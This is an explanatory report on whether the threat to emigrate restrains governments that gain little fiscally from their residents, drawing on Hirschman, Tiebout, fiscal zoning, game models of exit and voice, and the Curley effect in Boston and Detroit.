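# Does the threat to leave restrain governments that do not need their residents?

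## Leaving as a check on government

A dentist pays her town more in taxes than it spends on her, while another resident relies on the town to pay his rent and medical bills. If both move away, even for the same reason and to the same place, the town loses money when the dentist leaves and saves money when the other resident does. Only the dentist could have won concessions from the mayor by saying beforehand that she might leave.

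Economists and political theorists have long treated the freedom to leave as a check on government. A ruler who taxes too hard or governs badly loses people, the argument runs, and therefore has a reason to do better. This works if the people are like the dentist. What sets her apart is her net fiscal contribution: the taxes a resident pays minus what the government spends because that resident is there. Suppose she pays $9,000 a year and costs the town $5,000. Her departure then costs it $4,000 a year. If the man pays $1,000 and costs $12,000, his departure saves it $11,000. (Only spending that stops when the person goes belongs in this sum. The streetlight outside the dentist's house burns whoever lives there.)

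### Exit and voice

The usual terms for this subject, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone unhappy with a firm or an organisation can exit by taking her business elsewhere, or use voice by staying and complaining in the hope that things improve. With governments, exit means leaving a jurisdiction by choice, with somewhere to go, and voice means trying to change a government's conduct from within, by voting, protest, petition or lobbying. Hirschman at first assumed that exit took very little time, effort or money and that voice took a lot. The protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 persuaded him that voice is not always more demanding than exit.

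Hirschman's book was mostly about firms and their customers. He turned to governments in a 1978 essay, *Exit, Voice, and the State*, which begins with two stateless peoples of central Brazil. Among the Nambikuara, as the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described them in 1944, families who found a chief too demanding, or bad at finding food, left for a band they thought better run. Among the Kayapó, the losers of a formal duel had to leave the village. Hirschman expected these departures to have quite different effects on the people who stayed. A band that loses families to a better manager has some reason to manage better, but a faction that has just won a fight probably feels what he called "good riddance" when the losers go.

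He admitted that the anthropologists supplied little evidence on whether bands learned from losing members. He inferred that they must have, because otherwise the losing bands would have kept shrinking until everyone lived in one large group. But he conceded that large bands might simply work badly, which would also explain why that didn't happen.

In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), Charles Tiebout imagined well-informed households that could move freely among many towns, each choosing the town whose taxes and services suited it best. Economists now use the term Tiebout competition when jurisdictions compete for mobile residents through the taxes and services they offer.

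### Wealth that could leave

The part of Hirschman's essay that bears most directly on rulers is more about money than people. European wealth had once consisted mostly of land and buildings, but by the eighteenth century much of it was movable: coin, notes, company shares, ships, merchandise, and bills of exchange, which were written orders that let a merchant have a sum paid in another city without sending coin there.

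Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of Laws* (1748), thought that claims on foreign bankers had changed how princes behaved. Such a claim is harder to seize than a house or a chest of gold, because a prince may not know that it exists and its owner can send it anywhere. In his view, sudden confiscations therefore became unprofitable, and princes had to govern more prudently than they would have chosen to. The Scottish economist Sir James Steuart similarly argued in 1767 that owners can move this kind of wealth out of reach when a statesman tries to seize it, so he has to rely on skill as well as force.

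Adam Smith, whom Hirschman quotes at length, argued that a landowner is necessarily a citizen of the country where his estate lies, while the owner of "stock", meaning capital, is "properly a citizen of the world". If the tax collector pries too closely into his affairs, he will take his capital elsewhere. Because capital cultivates land and employs labour, the industry it supported then stops, and both the sovereign and everybody else lose revenue. Smith thought this was why governments that tried to tax capital settled for loose estimates of how much people had.

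Montesquieu wrongly credited the bill of exchange to medieval Jews, who he said needed a way to rescue their property after French kings had expelled them. Francesca Trivellato (2016), in *Between Usury and the "Spirit of Commerce"*, shows that this is a legend, which probably first appeared in print in a French book on maritime law in 1647. No single group invented bills of exchange. They developed in the late Middle Ages as a way to send money abroad, and by Montesquieu's day merchants of every kind used them. This error doesn't undermine his mechanism, which requires only that the bills existed. But his evidence is thin. In the chapter, he describes English kings who tortured Jews for their silver, but he names no prince who later held back for fear of losing merchants.

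In the same chapter, Montesquieu wrote of merchants that princes might have been "willing to get rid of their persons" but had no wish to part with their money. The prospect of losing that money restrained princes, so a merchant who left with nothing would not have restrained them. Céline Spector, writing on Montesquieu and drawing on Hirschman, states the underlying assumption that self-interest, rather than reason or virtue, regulates the passions of princes. If that is right, the restraint lasts only as long as princes have that interest.

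Turgot, the French economist and minister, hoped that the movement of people, like that of money, would restrain governments. In a letter of 1778 he predicted that America's offer of asylum to the oppressed of all nations would oblige European governments to be just and enlightened. Hirschman observed that Turgot was treating the state as a firm that improves its product because customers are leaving.

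By 1978, Hirschman had become doubtful about exit as a check on government, even when it was money that left. Owners of capital sometimes fled arbitrary rulers, as the eighteenth-century writers had expected. But they also fled, or threatened to, when a government proposed to tax the privileges of the rich or share out growth more evenly. The threat of exit can therefore stop a government from doing something that most of its residents want. He thought the threat was weaker in the largest countries, where capitalists feel that they have nowhere else to go and try to persuade the public and politicians instead.

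### When departure is a relief

The mass emigration of Europeans to America in the nineteenth century was a rough test of Turgot's prediction. In Hirschman's reading, the governments they left were mostly content with it. Emigration slowed population growth and the crowding of cities, and it never became large enough for anyone to think it was depriving industry of workers. It also removed discontented people, including, he noted, a good many actual and potential anarchists, socialists and reformers. He cites a statistical study of Italy in the decade before the First World War, which found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher.

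Here exit weakens voice, because the people most likely to complain have left. This may not be bad for those who remain. Many of the same European states were extending the vote during these decades, and Hirschman suggested that they could do so safely because so many of the disaffected had gone. He offered this as a conjecture, and said he had looked for discussion of it in the historical work on migration and found none. He had no doubt that the emigration of dissenters strengthens authoritarian governments in the short run, and many such governments have sped it up by deporting or banning their opponents.

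Elsewhere, emigration frightened governments. After the Second World War, Irish emigration to Britain reached 15 per thousand residents a year between 1956 and 1961, the highest rate in a century. Irish people who had once called emigration a safety valve began to talk of a country bleeding to death, and in 1958 the parties accepted without opposition a national economic plan meant to keep people at home. East Germany was losing people to West Germany in the same years, and its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961.

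Ireland is about the strongest case for the theory of exit, and even there Hirschman left the result open. Emigration fell in the 1960s, but the British economy was also weakening and may simply have had fewer jobs to offer. East Germany poses a different problem for the theory, because its government badly wanted people to stay and built a wall to keep them in. A government that is hurt by losing residents can improve their lives or stop them from leaving, and the harm does not by itself determine which it will do.

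Hirschman also asked why so few other countries had gone either way. One reason he gave was that other states restrict entry, so many people who would like to leave cannot. He thought, too, that small states keep people by offering things they could not take with them: peace, civil liberties, a fairer spread of incomes, and the comfort of a society whose odd ways they understand.

### Exit and exile

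Hirschman mentions deportation only in passing in his essay, and it needs its own term. Exile is departure that the government wants or compels, usually with no right to return. It can superficially resemble exit because the person leaves the country in both cases, but four tests distinguish the two.

One difference between exit and exile is whether the resident or the government chose the departure. Some cases are unclear, such as when the police offer a dissident a prison term or a one-way ticket and she signs the travel papers herself.

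The threat to leave depends, too, on whether another state will admit the person. A legal right to leave is of little use to someone no country will take, and a threat to use it is empty. A government that wants to exile someone also generally needs another country to accept him.

An emigrant who is allowed to return can still influence the place she left, and her old government may still hope to get her skills or savings back, but a ban on return ends both.

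The last test, to which Smith's argument applies, is whether the person keeps her property when she leaves. If she takes her capital with her, the government loses part of its tax base, but if she has to leave it behind, her departure may make the government richer.

The tests can give different results. The Irish worker in England is an easy case, because he went by choice and his new country let him in. The Jewish merchants of Montesquieu's legend are a harder case. They did not choose to leave France, but Lombardy took them in and their letters let them keep their property, so their exile would still have cost the king money. Other people leave by choice but have to abandon their houses and savings. Their governments have less reason to regret their departure than the king of France had to regret the merchants' exile.

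### What the government wants

The question is whether a government that gains nothing from its residents still loses anything when they leave. Some people expect AI to put governments in this position by supplying most of a country's output and revenue. One can study the question without deciding whether they are right.

If residents bring a government nothing of any kind, it loses nothing when they leave, and the question is already settled. The question is worth asking when "nothing" means no net revenue and no output that the government needs. The same people might still be soldiers, voters or an audience, or members of a nation that the rulers sincerely want to preserve. Whether such considerations are strong enough to restrain a government is an empirical question, and Montesquieu's argument doesn't help answer it because it is entirely about money.

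A government may want a resident to stay, not care, or want the resident gone. Let V be the most that the government would pay to keep a given resident. When V is positive, a threat to leave can win concessions worth up to V, or up to the cost of guarding the border if that is lower. When V is zero, the threat wins nothing, though the government has no reason to push the resident out either. When V is negative, the government would pay for the resident to leave, so the resident is threatening to do what the government wants.

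People often infer these attitudes from whether a border is open, which is an unreliable sign. An open border can reflect respect for freedom, but European governments that had long forbidden emigration also permitted it once it suited them. A closed border shows that a government wants to keep people, not that it treats them well. A single government can also hold all of these attitudes at once towards different residents, or more than one towards the same resident, like Montesquieu's princes, who were happy to lose the merchant but not his money.

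A government that does not care whether its residents stay could easily come to want them gone. A resident who pays no tax but still uses schools and hospitals costs the government money, so a government that looked only at its accounts would want that person to leave. If it first stopped paying for those services, it would have no need to exile anyone. It could neglect people where they were, and their threats to leave would not restrain it.

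No government is yet funded mainly by the output of AI systems, so evidence about how one would treat people who want to leave has to be indirect. Formal models predict when a threat to leave should succeed, given some assumption about what the government values. Public accounts show which residents pay in more than they take out, and oil states come closest to having revenue that does not depend on their residents' work. Natural experiments, which use accidents of weather, law or geography to separate cause from correlation, provide evidence on the effects of emigration itself. Records also show that governments have paid or forced paupers, convicts and dissidents to leave, and have competed to bring in defectors and scientists.

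## Economic models of why a government wants residents

Economists often cite Tiebout's 1956 paper as the reason to expect mobile residents to restrain a government. *Yardstick competition and spatial spillovers of economic infrastructure* (2026), a study of Cameroon's regions, is typical. It summarizes Tiebout in one sentence, then states without conditions that mobility disciplines local governments. Tiebout's claim was narrower and rested on seven assumptions, including one under which some towns try to lose residents.

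### Tiebout's seven assumptions

He was trying to solve a problem that the economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had described. To provide the right amount of policing or parkland, a government needs to know how much people value it. But someone who expects a tax bill to match his answer will understate it and hope that his neighbours pay. Tiebout replied that people reveal what they want when they choose a town, much as shoppers do when they buy something. He assumed that:

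1. People have settled tastes and move freely to the town that suits them best.
2. They know what every town charges and provides.
3. They have many towns to choose from.
4. No job ties anyone to a place. One can imagine, he wrote, that everybody lives on dividends.
5. No town's services help or harm the towns around it.
6. For any given set of services, there is a population at which the cost per resident is lowest.
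7. Towns below that population try to attract residents, towns above it do the opposite, and towns at it try to stay there.

The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, mocks Tiebout's fourth assumption as describing a world in which "nobody does any real work". The assumption would be less absurd in a country where machines did most of the work. But Tiebout's residents own their dividends and take them when they move, so a town still has something to gain from each resident. Residents would be worth much less to a government that owned the machines and paid them an allowance.

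In Tiebout's model, each town has a fixed set of taxes and services, and people sort themselves among the towns, so the towns don't respond to the threat of exit. Tiebout discusses discipline of officials mainly in a footnote, where he says that an official who can't keep taxes as low as similar towns do will lose his job, partly because those towns' costs are on the public record. Presumably the voters or the council would dismiss him, so this discipline depends on voice at least as much as on exit. The stronger idea that competition stops governments from taxing as much as they can came later. *Decentralized Finance and Local Public Goods* (2024) attributes it to Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, writing in 1980.

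### The best size for a town

The sixth assumption holds only if a town has something it can't expand, because otherwise the town would have no reason to stop growing. Tiebout's example is a beach. Suppose that, given the residents' tastes, the best population is 13,000 people, who need 500 yards of beach. A town with 600 yards can't double in size, because 26,000 people would need 1,000 yards.

When a town is below its best size, each newcomer helps pay for things it has to provide anyway. Tiebout pointed to new suburbs such as Levittown, near New York, which needed more people to reach an efficient size. He found it harder to imagine a city trying to lose residents, since no alderman "in his right political mind" would admit that his city was too big. He relied instead on overcrowding to drive people to suburbs with better schools and more parks. Towns already at the best size could stay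 there through zoning, the local rules on what people may build where, and through quiet agreements among estate agents.

One more resident helps the others if the marginal cost, which is what the newcomer adds to total spending, is less than the average cost, which is total spending divided by the number of residents. If a town of 10,000 spends $80 million a year, the average cost is $8,000. A newcomer who adds $5,000 to spending lowers the average, and one who adds $11,000 raises it. James Buchanan later analysed clubs in a similar way. An introduction to his work (Essential Scholars, 2023) gives the example of a shared swimming pool, where more members mean a smaller bill for each until the club reaches its best size.

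So a town can want some residents to leave even if they pay their full share. If it has 30,000 residents and a beach with room for 13,000, those who stay would be better off if some left, even if every resident had a high income.

### Keeping out households that cost more than they pay

Coate (2011) points out in *Property Taxation, Zoning, and Efficiency* that the towns in Tiebout's model charge every household the same tax. American towns have mostly taxed property instead, so some households can pay less in tax than the town spends on them. If a town spends $9,000 a year on each household and taxes houses at 3 per cent of their value, the owner of a $300,000 house pays $9,000. A family that builds a $100,000 house there pays $3,000 for the same schools and police, and the town's other households cover the remaining $6,000.

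Hamilton (1975), in *Zoning and Property Taxation in a System of Local Governments*, proposed that towns set a minimum value for houses. Fischel (2013), in *Fiscal Zoning and Economists' Views of the Property Tax*, calls this solution "elegant but ruthless". If the minimum is $300,000, the family with $100,000 to spend has to look elsewhere. Nobody builds above the minimum either, because the owner of a $600,000 house would pay $18,000 for $9,000 of services, and would do better in a town where every house is worth $600,000 and the tax rate is half as high. If there are enough towns to suit everyone, each town ends up with houses of a single value, and each household pays exactly what its services cost.

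Hamilton's ideal system is efficient, but no town in it loses net revenue when a household leaves, so the threat to leave puts no fiscal pressure on the town. Owners would still suffer if bad government lowered the price of their houses, and Fischel thinks this is why American homeowners watch their officials so closely. But they discipline those officials by voting rather than by threatening to leave.

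Real towns have tried to keep people out for fiscal reasons. Weston, Massachusetts, began as a set of estates founded by rich families who had left Boston to escape a high property tax. An early planning document there opposed multi-family housing because it attracted "a class of tenants who add nothing to the revenues of the town" and who raised its expenses. Boston would have liked to keep the rich families as taxpayers, but they left and then kept out the people Boston could less easily afford. More commonly, towns require each house to stand on a large plot. According to *Minimum Lot Size Zoning* (1969), nearly every American municipality that had felt the pressure of urban growth since the Second World War had adopted such a rule.

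Economists dispute how closely this resembles Hamilton's ideal. Peter Mieszkowski and George Zodrow accept his conclusion only if towns can charge every newcomer for the costs he brings, and they doubt that towns often can. Fischel thinks American zoning comes closer to the ideal than they suppose, though he concedes that most suburban residents have neighbours with twice or half their income.

Coate objects that towns would restrict housing more than they need to in order to cover their costs. An efficient system needs some towns with small, cheap houses, but homeowners in such a town could gain by banning new ones, which would make their own houses scarce and raise their price. In his model this incentive makes any efficient outcome unstable, and in his examples some people who would prefer small houses have to buy large ones. If that is right, towns exclude some households that would have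 covered their own costs.

Zoning usually exempts existing houses, so it can keep a poor household out, but it has no effect on a household that moved in when it was rich and has since lost its income.

### The surplus from a resident

For people who already live in a place, a simple formula gives the government's gain or loss. Let N be the number of residents, t the tax each pays in a year, and c what each costs in services. Let r be the government's income from other sources, such as oil or AI. What it has left over is then:

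surplus = r + N(t − c)

When one resident leaves, the government loses t and saves c, so its surplus changes by c − t. If t is $12,000 and c is $9,000, each departure costs it $3,000 a year. If it cares only about money, it would pay at most $3,000 a year to keep a resident.

Now suppose she loses her job and her tax falls to $4,000, while her services still cost $9,000. Her departure would save the government $5,000 a year, so the government would profit from any scheme to get her out that cost less than that. But it could also cut spending on her services to $4,000, after which her departure would make no difference to its budget.

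The government can therefore neglect residents instead of expelling them. With a million residents in her position, it would save the same $5 billion a year without paying for guards and transport. If it cut her services further, to $3,000, it would make $1,000 a year from her and would again prefer her to stay, even though it would be treating her worse than ever.

The government can't always reduce c, because courts may protect a pension or voters may defend a hospital. When it can't, it can save money only if people leave, so it has more reason to push them out.

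The outside income r does not affect the result. A government that becomes rich from oil or AI still loses $3,000 when a resident who pays $12,000 in taxes and costs $9,000 in services leaves. But the loss may matter less to it. A government with a million such residents and no outside income has a surplus of $3 billion, and it loses a tenth of that if 100,000 of them leave. With $27 billion of outside income, it would lose 1 per cent of its surplus. The sign of c − t changes only if residents' taxes fall or their services become more expensive, which could happen if AI took over their work as well as providing the government with income.

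Other governments can make the same calculation. If a household's departure would save its own town money, Hamilton's towns would often refuse to admit it, so the people with the least power to threaten exit may also have the fewest places to go. There are exceptions, because someone who can't find work in one country may earn a good living in another.

### Sharing a fixed fund

Residents can also have their own reasons to want others to leave. Suppose a country receives $10 billion a year from a fund and divides it equally among one million residents, who each get $10,000. If 100,000 leave and give up their claims, the remaining 900,000 each get about $11,111, without having done anything to earn the increase.

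Who gains when residents leave depends on the fund's rules. If people who leave keep their shares, as Tiebout's residents keep their dividends, nobody else gets more. If the law promises each resident $10,000 instead of an equal share of the total, the remaining residents get no more, and the treasury keeps the $1 billion it would have paid to those who left.

A fund like this works against Tiebout's reason for wanting newcomers, which was to share the overheads. Let D be the fund's yearly income, F the yearly cost of things the country must pay for whatever its population, such as an army, and N the number of residents. The amount left per resident is (D − F)/N. Suppose the country has 1 million residents and D is $10 billion. If F is $4 billion, there is $6,000 for each resident, and the departure of 100,000 people raises this to $6,667. If F is $14 billion, each resident owes $4,000 in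 tax, and the same departures raise the bill to $4,444. In this simple case, residents stop being useful to one another as taxpayers once the fund more than covers the overheads. They might still be useful as customers, colleagues or soldiers.

### Marginal and average cost

The c in the surplus formula has to be the marginal cost, which is the spending that would stop if the resident left. Suppose the government spends an average of $9,000 per resident, but $6,000 of this goes on defence and interest on old debt, which it must pay whether or not any one resident stays. If a resident who pays $4,000 in tax leaves, the government saves only $3,000 and is $1,000 worse off. An official who used the average cost would calculate a net saving of $5,000 and might pay to get her to leave.

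This choice makes a large difference in real accounts. *New Findings on the Fiscal Impact of Immigration in the United States* (Orrenius, 2017) compares two ways of counting what governments spent on the same immigrants and their dependants in 2013. If the count includes an average share of defence, debt interest and similar items, their taxes fall short of the spending by $5,021 a head. If it includes only the spending that they add, their marginal cost, the shortfall is $782 a head, and the federal government has a surplus of $963. Orrenius, who sat on the National Academies panel that produced the estimates, considers marginal cost clearly the better guide to future policy.

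For Americans whose parents were born in the country, her second method raises the shortfall from $3,608 to $4,364, evidently because it charges them for the defence and interest it no longer charges to immigrants. The government wouldn't save $4,364 if one of them emigrated, because its defence spending wouldn't fall.

The National Academies' *The New Americans* (1997) says that spending on national defence need not rise when the population grows, while spending on income support must. Most spending lies between the two. The National Academies' *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2017) treats the cost of education and health care as roughly proportional to the number of people who use them, and the cost of roads, administration and police as only partly so. A few more pupils may cost almost nothing in a half-empty school but require a new building once the school is full.

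The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculates that from 1994 to 2023 an additional person with average characteristics brought American governments more revenue than he cost, excluding pure public goods such as defence. City Journal's *No, More Immigration Won't Fix the Federal Budget* replies that this ignores how discretionary spending rises with population. Both may be right over different periods. If one person leaves this year, few budgets change. If a tenth of the population leaves for good, the government can eventually close schools and lay off police, and c moves closer to the average. But it will still owe money on the schools it built, so the savings from departures may be smaller than the costs of arrivals and come more slowly.

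### What the formula leaves out

The formula puts the same value on two residents who pay and cost the same, even if one votes for the mayor and the other campaigns against him. A mayor who wants to win the next election would value them differently, and may prefer a supporter who costs the town $5,000 to an opponent who brings in $3,000. A government can also value residents because loyal ones make reliable soldiers or because a shrinking population embarrasses the people in charge. If b is what all this is worth to the government in money, the most it would pay to keep someone becomes t − c + b, but that amount can't be calculated until someone measures b.

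The case of schoolchildren suggests that b can be large. By most calculations a family with children costs an American town more than it pays, and about two-thirds of households have no child in the local schools, yet towns keep letting developers build family homes. Fischel explains this partly by money, since good schools raise house prices and a town can't have good schools without children. He also argues that people value schools as the main way adults get to know one another outside work. Towns do often admit families that cost them money, but this explanation is convenient for Fischel, because he is defending the claim that towns zone for fiscal reasons and needs to account for the families they admit at a loss.

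Tiebout's model also leaves out force. Its residents can leave whenever they like and take their wealth with them, but a government may be able to stop them at the border or seize their property when they go. If a resident pays $3,000 a year more in taxes than the government spends on her, and it seizes her $200,000 house when she leaves, the lost revenue would take more than sixty years to exceed the value of the house, even without counting interest.

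## Game models of when a threat to leave works

A government that could seize a resident's house has to compare what it can take from her now with what it would lose if she left. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, model this comparison as a game, which is a description of who can act, in what order, and how much each outcome is worth to each player. The usual way to solve a game like this is to work backwards from the last decision, because each player can foresee what the other will do.

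### Moves and payoffs

Before the game starts, the government has taken something from a citizen. It may have raised her taxes, cut a service or removed a right. Clark and colleagues set the value of what it took at 1 and measure everything else against that. The citizen can respond in three ways:

- She can leave. She gets E, which is how much better off she is elsewhere than if she had stayed and accepted the loss. The government keeps the 1.
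- She can accept the loss and carry on as before, which Clark and colleagues call loyalty. She gets 0. The government gets 1 + L, where L is what it gains from having her stay.
- She can use voice, at a cost of c to herself. If the government gives way, she gets 1 − c and it gets L. If it ignores her, she chooses again. Leaving now gives her E − c and the government 1, while staying gives her −c and the government 1 + L.

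(In the surplus formula, c was the cost of a resident's services. Here it is the cost of protesting.)

L is V, the most a government would give up to keep a resident, measured in units of whatever it took from her. A loyal citizen in this game stays because she has no better option, whereas Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean an attachment that makes people reluctant to leave.

### When the government gives way

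When a citizen's protest fails, she has lost c whether she leaves or stays, so she leaves if E is above 0 and otherwise stays. The government can foresee this. If E is 0 or less, it gets L by giving way and 1 + L by ignoring her, so it ignores her however valuable she is. If E is above 0, she will leave if ignored, so the government gets L by giving way and 1 by ignoring her. It therefore gives way only if E > 0 and L > 1.

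Clark and colleagues call a government dependent on a citizen if L is above 1 and autonomous if it is 1 or less. The same government can be dependent on a surgeon and autonomous towards her neighbour.

Let E be 0.5 and c be 0.2. If L is 1.5, the government gets 1.5 by giving way and 1 by letting the citizen leave, so it gives way. She ends up with 0.8, more than the 0.5 she would get by leaving, so she protests and wins. If L is 0.3, the government would get only 0.3 by giving way, so it would ignore her. Protesting would lower her payoff by 0.2 and she would still have to leave, so she leaves at once. The government would have liked her to stay without its giving way, which would have left it with 1.3, but her staying is worth too little for it to return the 1 it took.

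A citizen with a very good alternative may leave without giving the government a chance to respond. If E is 0.9, she prefers leaving to the 0.8 she could win by protesting. Clark and colleagues think this is why wealthy people often leave repressive countries even though they might have forced the government to back down.

In another version of the game, the government first decides whether to take anything. At L = 1.5 and E = 0.5 it takes nothing, because it would have to give back whatever it took. The people with the most power therefore rarely need to protest. The paper's example is the Wallenberg family, which reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen".

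This makes the theory hard to test. Successful threats leave little trace, and a quiet population may be content or trapped. Most observers thought East Germany's government was stable and had little need of its citizens' support, until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989 and gave East Germans a way out. In Clark and colleagues' reading, the protests that followed revealed that the government had depended on its citizens. But *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006) points out that protest was also becoming safer that year, because the Soviet Union had not intervened against change in Poland and Hungary. E rose and c fell at about the same time, so their effects can't be separated in this case.

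### Bluffing and organising

In practice neither side knows the other's values, and this can help a citizen who has nowhere to go. Suppose the government believes she would leave with probability p if it ignored her. It expects 1 + (1 − p)L from ignoring her and gets L from giving way, so it gives way if p is above 1/L. If L is 1.5, p must be above two-thirds. If L is 1 or less, no bluff can work.

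The citizen also has to guess how much the government needs her. At E = 0.5 and c = 0.2, protesting is worthwhile if she thinks there is at least a 40 per cent chance that the government needs her enough to give way. Some people who protest will have guessed wrong, which is how Clark and colleagues explain protests that governments ignore. Others will leave because they wrongly conclude that the government doesn't need them, so a dependent government can lose people it would have made concessions to keep.

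Gehlbach's model covers an earlier step, when people decide whether to organise. Citizens and leaders divide a benefit worth 1. If the citizens are disorganised, the leaders offer them just enough to stop them leaving. If they have organised, the two sides bargain and split evenly what they jointly gain by avoiding a departure. Suppose each side would get 0.2 if the citizens left. Disorganised citizens then get 0.2 and organised ones get 0.5, so organising is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.3. If the leaders would instead get 0.6 from a departure, organised citizens get only 0.3, and organising is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.1. People may therefore give up on organising while the leaders would still prefer them to stay.

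Gehlbach's example is Russian workers in the 1990s, who often put up with long wage delays without striking. The delays were most common at firms that dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from workers leaving. But those workers also had few other jobs to go to, which in his model makes organising more attractive. The example therefore fits only if the employers' indifference to workers leaving outweighed the workers' lack of other jobs.

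### Oil money and political support

Clark and colleagues define L broadly to include taxes, investment, votes and what they call legitimacy, which roughly means that people accept the government's right to rule. A government that needed nobody's taxes could still have an L above 1 if it badly wanted support.

They use the game to explain the political resource curse, the association between natural-resource revenue and authoritarian government. Governments funded by oil don't need to accept limits on their power in exchange for taxes. If this is right, the share of revenue that comes from oil should matter more than the amount, and oil should do more to prevent new democracies than to destroy existing ones. They note that Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States had entrenched democratic institutions well before they had oil revenue.

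One step in this explanation is weaker than it looks, because oil income does not enter the calculation in their tax version of the game. A government can raise an investor's tax from, say, 20 to 50 per cent, collect it once and lose him, or keep the lower rate and tax him indefinitely. It keeps the lower rate if it values next year's revenue at 60 per cent or more of this year's (1 − 20/50). Oil income might make the investor's future taxes matter less to the government, but it would also make the money the government could seize today matter less, so the choice would be the same.

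The argument works better when the government takes something other than money. A ruler who closes the newspapers to feel safer may lose some taxpayers, but that loss matters less if he has oil revenue. He can also use that revenue to buy support he would otherwise have to earn, which lowers L directly. Revenue from AI would probably have similar effects. It would not by itself make seizing property more attractive, but a government that had it would lose less by refusing people rights.

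Foreign aid differs from oil because donors can withdraw it. Clark and colleagues argue that aid can make a government depend less on its citizens and more on its donors, who can then demand reforms if their threat to stop paying is believable.

### When both values fall

E depends partly on whether another state will admit the citizen, and history and experiments offer some evidence of how willing states are. The same skill often raises both E and L, because a surgeon is useful at home and abroad. If machines did surgeons' work everywhere, both could fall. Suppose L drops from 1.5 to 0.3 and E from 0.5 to −0.2. The surgeon would then stay, and the government would keep what it took.

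If another country then offered her a place, raising E back to 0.5, she would leave and be better off. But the government would not change its behavior, so the offer would help only those who accepted it.

Clark and colleagues define exit more broadly than leaving a country. It also includes voting for a different party, working less, or moving one's savings. A person whom no other country would admit could therefore still threaten to exit in a democracy, as long as the government needed her vote.

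### A resident the government would rather lose

Clark and colleagues assume that L is above 0. This report extends their game to negative values. Cases where L is negative are easy to find on a small scale. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa notes that a hospital may prefer to lose a homeless patient, or a school may prefer to lose a pupil with special needs, because this improves its image.

A government with a negative L never gives way. Returning what it took would leave it with L, which is below 0, while ignoring her gives it 1 if she leaves and 1 + L if she stays. For a citizen with E = 0.5, the result is the same as at L = 0.3, and she leaves without protesting. But the government now has a different interest in whether she can leave:

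| L | Government's payoff if she can leave (E = 0.5) | Payoff if she can't (E ≤ 0) | What the government would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 (it gives way) | 2.5 | up to 1 to close the border |
| 0.3 | 1 (she leaves) | 1.3 | up to 0.3 to close the border |
| −0.5 (extension) | 1 (she leaves) | 0.5 | up to 0.5 to get her out |

Suppose L is −0.5 and E is −0.3, so she would rather stay. The government could pay her 0.4 to go, and both would be better off. It could also make her life at home worse by more than 0.3, which might be cheaper. In the original game, the government can do neither. Gehlbach rules out departures that benefit both sides because he thinks voice would make little sense if they existed.

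An open border can also make mistreatment more tempting. At L = −0.5, a government that doesn't take the citizen's property gets −0.5. If she can't leave, taking it raises the government's payoff to 0.5, a gain of 1. If she can leave and E is 0.5, taking it also drives her out, which raises the payoff to 1, a gain of 1.5.

### The Curley effect

Elections can give a politician a reason to want even people who pay a lot of tax to leave. *The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2005) describes how an incumbent can gain votes through policies that drive opponents out, even when the place becomes poorer. The effect is named after James Michael Curley, a mayor of Boston whose supporters were mostly poor Irish Catholics and who was openly hostile to the richer Protestants of English descent. When a British officer asked early in the First World War if he might recruit Bostonians, Curley told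 him to "take every damn one of them". Curley won four elections for mayor between 1913 and the 1940s.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a city has two groups of voters, and the mayor belongs to one of them and cares only about his share of the vote. He can tax each member of the other group and give the money to his own, though some of it is wasted. Voters weigh both whether a candidate shares their identity and how the mayor's policies have treated them. The people he taxes can move away.

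A small tax raises that share if it drives out enough opponents, if people vote strongly enough by group, and if the waste is not too large. The tax is also more likely to help if his next challenger comes from the other group, because he has no identity advantage over a rival from his own group.

In a hypothetical city, 80 per cent of the 50,000 Irish voters and 20 per cent of the 50,000 English voters support the mayor, giving him half the vote. A tax on the English lowers his support among them by five points and, because so much of the money is wasted, raises it among the Irish by only one. His share of the vote falls to 48 per cent if nobody leaves and to just under 49 per cent if 2,000 English voters leave, but rises to about 56 per cent if 20,000 leave.

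The tax therefore gains him votes if people can easily leave the city, but otherwise loses him votes. This reverses the usual argument that mobility restrains governments. The problem is also worse when he is patient, because migration takes years to change an electorate.

The mayor's Irish supporters can also lose when the English leave. If the two groups do complementary work, Irish wages fall, and in the model this loss can exceed what the Irish receive from the tax, even if none of the revenue is wasted.

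Politicians who also care about money have some reason to hold back. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that these politicians might instead seek revenue from people who work in the city but can't vote there. Revenue from AI would suit them even better, since raising it need not bring any voters into the city.

### Boston and Detroit

Glaeser and Shleifer apply their theory to Curley, to Coleman Young of Detroit, and to Robert Mugabe's treatment of white farmers in Zimbabwe. In Boston, Curley built playgrounds and bathhouses in Irish neighbourhoods while the cobblestones of wealthy Beacon Hill fell apart, and he gave public jobs mostly to his supporters. The city's population grew by 19.5 per cent between 1910 and 1950, compared with 39.3 per cent for Massachusetts. By 1950 the old Protestant elite had gone.

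But streetcars and then cars made it easy to live in the suburbs, and Boston covered only 48 square miles. People who moved a few miles to Brookline or Newton still counted towards the population of Massachusetts but not of Boston, so a city this small would have grown more slowly than its state under almost any mayor.

Curley's results also fit the theory badly. By Glaeser and Shleifer's list, he won three of his four races for mayor up to 1929 but only one of five between 1937 and 1951, when the electorate should have suited him better. Their model could partly explain this. The last mayor from the old elite won in 1925, so Curley's later opponents may have shared more of his appeal. If so, driving out his enemies would have left him with rivals who were harder to beat.

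Detroit changed faster. Young became its first black mayor in 1973, winning by four points as more than 90 per cent of each race voted for its own candidate. Between 1970 and 1990 the black share of the population rose from 43.7 to 75.7 per cent, while the total fell from 1.51 million to 1.03 million. Young beat his last white opponent by 32 points, but his margins over black opponents were 18, 20 and finally 12. This roughly fits the model, in which shared identity helps less against a rival from the same group.

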